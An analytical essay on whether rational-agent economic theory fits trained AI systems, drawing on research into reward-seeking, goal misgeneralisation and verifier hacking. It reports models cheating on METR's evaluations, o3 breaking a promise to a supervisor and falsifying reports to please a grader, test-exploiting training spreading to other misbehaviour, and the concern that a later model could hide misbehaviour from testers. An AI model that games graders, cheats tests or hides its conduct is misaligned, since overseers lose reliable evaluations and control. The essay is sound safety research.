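Economic theory starts with an agent that has a goal and chooses the best way to reach it. Engineers start with a neural network and adjust its parameters until its behaviour scores well. A theorem about the economist's agent applies to the engineer's network only under certain assumptions:

- The system pursues the reward that the theorem assigns to it.
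- It finds a best response, the course of action that earns the most of that reward.
- Its real options are the ones in the model.
- It knows the rules that connect its actions to its reward, and believes them.

A proof that uses several of these assumptions fails if any one of them is false. Each row below gives a result that relies on one assumption and a way that assumption could fail.

| Assumption | A result that relies on it | How the assumption could fail |
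|---|---|---|
| Pursues the assigned reward | Agents that can sign binding contracts maximize their total reward | A model does not value the payment |
| Finds a best response | The cheapest contract that rewards hard work induces it | The agent is nearly indifferent, so a small error changes its choice |
| Has only the listed options | If a causal diagram has no path through a variable, the agent has no incentive to control it | The system finds a path that the diagram leaves out |
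| Knows and believes the rules | A robot that is unsure what people want lets them switch it off | The robot's beliefs about what people want are wrong |

Results about rational agents differ in how much they assume about the system. The off-switch game assumes that the robot wants what the human wants, chooses well, has accurate beliefs, and has no way to learn what the action is worth except from the human. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem that an incomplete reward can lead to ruin assumes less. It mainly requires some process that pushes the stated reward as high as it will go, and the system need not know or believe anything.

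### Reward as a training signal

Most criticism concerns the assumption that a trained system pursues its reward. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), the alignment researcher Alex Turner argued that reward instead determines which of the network's recent computations the training algorithm strengthens. He compared this to a person who enjoys eating pizza with friends. The enjoyment strengthens the thoughts that led to the meal, such as the thought that the shop is nearby, but it strengthens a desire for enjoyment itself only if the person was thinking about enjoyment at the time.

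Suppose engineers press a button to reward a robot each time it puts trash in a bin. Training strengthens whatever helps the robot recognize trash and pick it up. If the robot later learns what the button does, it has no particular reason to press it, because a desire for reward never guided its earlier decisions. It may even have a reason to avoid the button, since pressing it would train the robot to care about buttons and so put away less trash.

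Turner calls a system a reward optimizer if it reliably prefers getting reward without finishing the task to finishing the task without getting reward. He does not expect reinforcement learning to produce many such systems.

Textbook proofs that some learning algorithms converge to the policy with the highest reward seem to contradict Turner, but he argues that real robots will not explore widely enough for these proofs to apply. Value iteration, one such algorithm, keeps an estimate of how good each situation is and repeatedly passes the value of good situations back to the ones that lead to them. If a drug on the other side of the world would be extremely rewarding, the algorithm will eventually send the agent there. Turner replies that people do not become addicted to a drug merely because it would be rewarding, since most of them never try it. Real robots will not try every possible action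 either, because doing so would soon destroy them.

This argument seems right for robots but weaker for programs. A language model can attempt the same coding problem thousands of times during training, and a failed attempt costs almost nothing. This training comes closer to the theorems' conditions than anything that happens to a person or a robot.

Training selects for systems that get high reward, but this does not necessarily produce systems that seek reward. Turner points out that evolution selected for reproductive success and produced people who mostly pursue other things. Selecting for reward also selects equally for anything that always accompanies it. If the rewarded object is always red, training favours a system that seeks red objects as much as one that seeks reward.

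Turner does not rule out reward optimizers, since some people do seem to care about pleasure for its own sake. In a 2023 note, he limited the essay to one family of training methods, which includes PPO. He also said in the essay that he had not analysed reinforcement learning that starts from a pretrained language model. This gap is important because such a model has already learned a great deal about reward from text, so thoughts about reward can occur from the start of reinforcement learning, and the algorithm can strengthen them.

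### The right reward and the wrong goal

A system can also learn the wrong goal from a correct reward, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a well-known example from 2022. Researchers rewarded a video game agent for collecting a coin, which was at the right end of every training level. The agent learned to run to the right, and when the coin was somewhere else, it ran past it.

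The theory of incomplete contracts does not cover this case, because the contract was complete. It rewarded the agent only for reaching the coin. A rational agent that knew this would have looked for the coin, but the trained agent had no knowledge of the contract. It had trained only on levels where running right and seeking the coin earned the same reward, so more training on those levels could not have taught it the difference. The designers could have added levels with the coin in other places, but only if they had thought of the difference themselves.

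The designers may therefore not foresee every situation that the reward should cover, or every goal that would earn the same reward in training. Bergemann and colleagues cite goal misgeneralisation as one reason their theory treats an AI system's preferences as unknown. This is more realistic than assuming that the designer chooses the agent's goal, but the designer must then estimate how likely each possible goal is.

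### Self-interest and competence

Kolt doubts that economic incentives would work on AI agents. Employers and lawmakers use bonuses and penalties to harness people's self-interest, and he thinks AI agents arguably have none. He quotes the legal scholars Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey, who observe that robots do not necessarily care about money. Engineers might be able to make an AI agent care about its own finances, but Kolt thinks this could make matters worse by creating the conflict of interest that the law of agency exists to control.

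Kolt worries that a system will ignore pay because it already has a programmed goal. This argument applies to payments made to a finished system, and it has much less force against the use of reward in training. Lemley and Casey add that robots "will maximize whatever they are programmed to maximize". Turner would dispute that, because he worries that nobody can program a system's goal by choosing a reward.

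Kolt also argues that incentives address the wrong problem. A disloyal chief executive lacks the right motivation, but an AI customer-service agent that misstates a company's policy often lacks competence. A bonus will not help an agent that is already doing its best. This was a fair description of many failures when Kolt wrote, and it still fits some. For example, several of the weaker models in Malenfant's experiment could not follow the format of the game. But Kolt acknowledges research on AI systems that deceive people, and says that AI agents cannot be relied on to act in their users' interests even if they have no interests of their own.

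Some recent failures involve a great deal of competence. In June 2026, METR (2026), an organization that tests advanced AI systems, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that a model completes half the time. The test has more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same setup. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test or uses a forbidden strategy instead of solving the task.

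| How METR treats cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | over 270 hours | beyond what the test can measure reliably |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, and METR does not consider any of them a robust measurement. Excluding the cheating attempts does not solve the problem, because it leaves no data for several of the longest and most informative tasks.

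The result bears on the assumption that a system has only the options included in the formal model, because Sol found strategies other than the legitimate ones the testers had in mind. It does not show that Sol values reward, since a habit of exploiting tests could produce the same behaviour. METR thinks the wording of prompts and tasks also affects how often models cheat. It evaluated Sol under a confidentiality agreement that required OpenAI to approve the published post, although METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

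### Preferences as a description of choices

One reply to Turner and Kolt is that economists never needed agents to have goals in any deep sense. An auctioneer can raise money without knowing how bidders' brains work. Bergemann and colleagues say that "AI preferences" can be shorthand for coherent behaviour. If a system's choices are consistent enough, an economist can describe them as maximizing some utility function, whatever happens inside the network. Bergemann and colleagues expect commercial pressure to make future systems more consistent.

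Researchers can test whether a single set of utilities describes a trained system's choices. Suppose that a system chooses outcome A over B 73% of the time, and B over C 73% of the time. In a standard model of noisy choice, A is then one unit of utility above B, and B is one unit above C, so the system should choose A over C 88% of the time. If it chooses A much less often than that, no single set of utilities describes its choices under that model.

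*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) applies a framework of this kind to the probabilities a model gives to its possible next words. The researchers stress that the way language models work does not guarantee consistency, so they test for it. For example, they count a model that has to answer "A" or "B" as having complete preferences only if it gives no probability to any other answer.

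The evidence so far suggests that larger models have more consistent preferences. *Utility Engineering* (2025) asked models to choose between pairs of outcomes. The larger models chose more decisively and more often kept the same preference when the wording changed. They were also less likely to prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and a utility function predicted their choices more accurately.

#### Whether the preferences motivate anything

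A consistent set of answers is useful to a mechanism designer only if the same preferences guide the system's behaviour elsewhere. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this with seven language models. They first asked each model to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving the lives of people from different countries or adopting different policies. The utilities estimated from these answers predicted 94.4% of choices on held-out pairs, so the preferences were coherent.

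Zhou and Ackerman then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical incidents, and to translate from Chinese. The prompt described a competition and said that if the model's work won, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome. The model had ranked that outcome high in one version of the prompt and low in the other. Three AI judges compared the two pieces without knowing which was which. The researchers also ran this kind of comparison with other changes to the prompt.

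| Version of the prompt | Compared with | How often its work won |
|---|---|---|
| An outcome the model prefers | An outcome it ranked low | 51.2% |
| Urges the model to do well | No such encouragement | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer or translator | "Skilled" writer or translator | 61.2% |
| A harmful outcome | No outcome | 40.5% |

Offering the models outcomes they preferred made no detectable difference to the quality of their essays, even in a test of 8,400 pairs. Larger gaps in utility did not improve the essays, and neither did letting the models reason before writing. The models wrote no better when offered the prospect of saving 1,000 lives than when offered nothing.

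This is a serious problem for the idea that a model's stated preferences are like those of a rational agent. Hadfield and Koh observed that AI systems need not dislike work. If a model doesn't mind the extra work of writing a better essay, even a slight preference for the outcome should lead it to write one. The models could write better essays, and did when the prompt urged them to.

The models may not have believed that the competition was real, in which case the assumption about rules failed. That explanation is incomplete, because the models did worse work when the sponsor would fund something harmful, so they did not simply ignore the outcome. Zhou and Ackerman chose those harmful outcomes because developers had probably trained models to avoid helping with them. This fits the view that the models were responding to cues they had seen in training.

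Zhou and Ackerman conclude that worrying preferences in such surveys are not necessarily a safety concern. That seems fair within the limits of their experiment, which measured only writing quality and did not include the most advanced models. They cite another 2026 study in which models' preferences did predict the donations they recommended and the requests they refused. A preference might therefore affect which option a model picks without making it try harder. Their result should make designers doubtful about rewarding models with outcomes the models claim to like, at least until someone shows that a particular model works harder for them.

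### What training favours

Another reply is that incentive analysis can describe the training process. *Two notions of a goal* separates the optimization that happens while a system learns from the optimization it does when it acts. If a system stops learning when training ends, only the second continues. A developer who asks which behaviour a reward favours is asking about the optimization during learning, so the answer does not depend on whether the finished system has any goal.

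The boat scored more points by circling than by racing, so the algorithm strengthened the moves that led to circling. This did not require anything in the system to value points. Researchers can use the multitask result in the same way, to predict that training on behavior that is easy to measure will weaken behavior that is not. Turner accepts that asking what training selects for is useful, mainly for thinking of possible failures, but he wants researchers then to ask whether a network would plausibly learn each one.

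Describing what training favours is not enough to defend every theorem. The off-switch game and the contract theorem are about agents that reason about a new order or offer when they receive it. A description of what training favours covers such agents only if training included similar orders and offers. Otherwise, the theorem has to assume something about the finished system.

#### Measuring whether a model seeks reward

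Højmark and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organization that studies deceptive AI, tested finished systems more directly. They define reward-seeking as how far a model's behaviour depends on what it believes will be rewarded by the grader, the automated process that scores its work. This is difficult to measure because a model that aims to help its users and a model that aims to please its grader behave identically whenever the grader rewards what helps users.

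The researchers therefore changed what models believed by training each one on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles, that described what the grader prefers. In early tests, a model that learned the grader's preference often assumed that other people shared it. So the researchers made two copies of each model. One learned that the grader prefers one thing and that someone else, such as OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite. The other learned the reverse. Comparing the copies shows whose preference the model follows.

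The tests used saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but it could finish its coding task only by breaking that promise.

| Version of o3 | Breaks promise if it believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Breaks promise if it believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
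|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

A second test, in which the model could falsify reports, showed a similar pattern. The researchers also tested preferences with no moral content, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks in code. Across four saved versions, o3 increasingly followed the grader over users, OpenAI's leadership and European law. Its choices between those other authorities changed much less. The increase was clear on two of the four main coding tests and mixed on the other two.

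To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three models, each to please a known authority, and the method usually identified the right authority. The exception was the model trained to please users, which leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four tests. They attribute this to the model's training, because the original model already favoured the grader. This is plausible, but it means the method may overstate how much some models care about graders.

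The late version of o3 is closer to the economist's agent than Turner's essay suggests. It had beliefs about what earned reward and acted on them. It still does not clearly meet Turner's definition of a reward optimizer, because breaking the promise completed the task. In one transcript the researchers selected, a late version ignored a user's request for an odd number after seeing that a grader rewarded even ones. That is closer to choosing reward over the task, but one selected transcript cannot show how often this happens.

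These results also show how much a model's behaviour depends on what it believes the rules are, since the 78-point difference came from false documents. A designer could write a perfect reward and still get bad behaviour from a model that misunderstood what the grader wanted. A model might also behave well only because it expects a grader to check. Højmark and colleagues point out that standard training would have trouble correcting this, because a model that correctly guesses what the grader wants earns as much reward as one that shares its developers' aims.

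#### What cheating teaches

Højmark and colleagues then tested models that Redwood Research had trained to exploit flaws in their tests. They measured which of two ways of writing a list in code the models preferred, a choice unrelated to cheating. In OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, beliefs about the grader changed the choice by 33 percentage points on average before this training and 86 points after it. In Kimi K2.5, the effect rose from 2 points to 15. Learning to cheat had apparently made both models more responsive to graders in general.

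In experiments from 2025, training models to cheat openly led to other kinds of bad behaviour on unrelated prompts. The multitask model of incentives does not predict this. In that model, a mechanic whose bonus leads him to neglect diagnosis has only shifted hours to other work, and would shift them back if the garage dropped the bonus. A network's parameters affect everything it does, so training that rewards one kind of cheating can change its behaviour in situations where cheating is not rewarded. Adding text to the training prompt so that the rewarded behaviour conflicts less with the developer's intentions can reduce the problem but does not eliminate it.

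### Whether warnings carry over better than assurances

A warning is a result that some best response to a reward is harmful, and an assurance is a result that no best response is. The replies so far suggest, as a rule of thumb, that an assurance is useful only if the trained system is close to a best responder as the theoretical model defines one. A warning seems to require much less, because training only has to produce one of the harmful responses.

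Training may not find the behavior that scores highest. Suppose that honest work on a coding task scores 0.8 and an exploit scores 1. An ideal learner would use the exploit. But if the untrained model would try it once in a million attempts, and training consists of 100,000 attempts, there is only about a 10% chance that the exploit ever occurs, and the algorithm cannot strengthen a behavior that never occurs. If the model would instead try it once in 10,000 attempts, the exploit is almost certain to occur, even though the incentive is the same.

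*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) shows both outcomes in an experiment. The researchers trained a model to explain decisions by citing the features that determined them, and could calculate each explanation's quality exactly. Training on this exact score for 150 steps raised the model's average result on new problems from 0.731 to 0.871. They then trained the same model with scoring rules that had various gaps.

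One rule checked only whether the cited features were enough to determine the decision, and the model learned to add irrelevant ones. In one explanation, it cited eight features when only three mattered. Three kinds of problems appeared in all. A fourth kind of gap did no harm, so a warning about it would have been wrong for this model and length of training, though a longer run or a stronger model might have exploited it.

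Another rule in the experiment scored only the final outcome. In 137 of the 150 steps, it gave the model nothing to learn from, and the true score drifted down to 0.714. An analysis of incentives would not reveal this failure, because the model did not exploit the rule. The PPO-trained assistant in the Minecraft game failed in a similar way.

So warnings carry over better than assurances, but only for a learner capable enough to find the harmful response. This condition matters less as systems improve. A more capable system is more likely to find a best response and to understand the rules, which should make both warnings and assurances more accurate. It is also more likely to find options that nobody listed, which weakens only the assurances. Greater capability does not by itself give a system the right goal, and the results for o3 suggest that more training can lead it towards the grader's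 goal.

#### Results that ask less of the agent

Assurances that do not require a best response would help. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) proposes a definition that could provide one: a proxy reward is unhackable if raising the expected proxy can never lower the expected true reward. The condition covers any change of policy, so it protects against a poor learner as well as a perfect one.

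A proxy can rank every answer correctly and still give a higher score to a model that has become worse. Suppose a proxy scores three answers 0, 1 and 2, and their true values are 0, 1 and 1.5. A model that always gives the middle answer scores 1 on both measures. If training changes it to give the best answer 55% of the time and the worst answer 45% of the time, its average proxy score rises to 1.1 but its average true value falls to about 0.83. Language models choose their answers partly at random, so a proxy for them has to be right about how much better one answer is than another, which few designers could guarantee.

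Some warnings require even weaker assumptions, because they depend only on what the designer can observe. Verifier errors are common in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks and scores each answer. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) proves that the training record cannot reveal which of the approved answers are wrong. Suppose that a checker approves two answers to a question. Both might be correct, or the second might be wrong and exploit a flaw in the checker. The model receives the same scores in either case, so training proceeds identically and leaves the same record, even if that record includes the model's parameters and gradients.

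Reward can therefore rise while the share of wrong answers grows, and developers cannot use the record to suppress only the wrong ones. The proof makes no assumption about the model's goals or how well it reasons, so it applies to trained systems as directly as to ideal rational agents. It does assume that developers have no other information about which answers are correct. They can avoid this result by independently checking a sample of answers, which is a form of better monitoring, the usual remedy in economics.

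Sol misbehaved openly, which METR finds somewhat reassuring because it suggests that OpenAI would also notice more dangerous tendencies. If a later model cheated much less, METR would worry that it had learned to avoid detection. To tell whether such a model was well-behaved or hiding its misbehaviour, outside testers would need extensive access to the developer's internal systems, which they do not usually have before a model's release.
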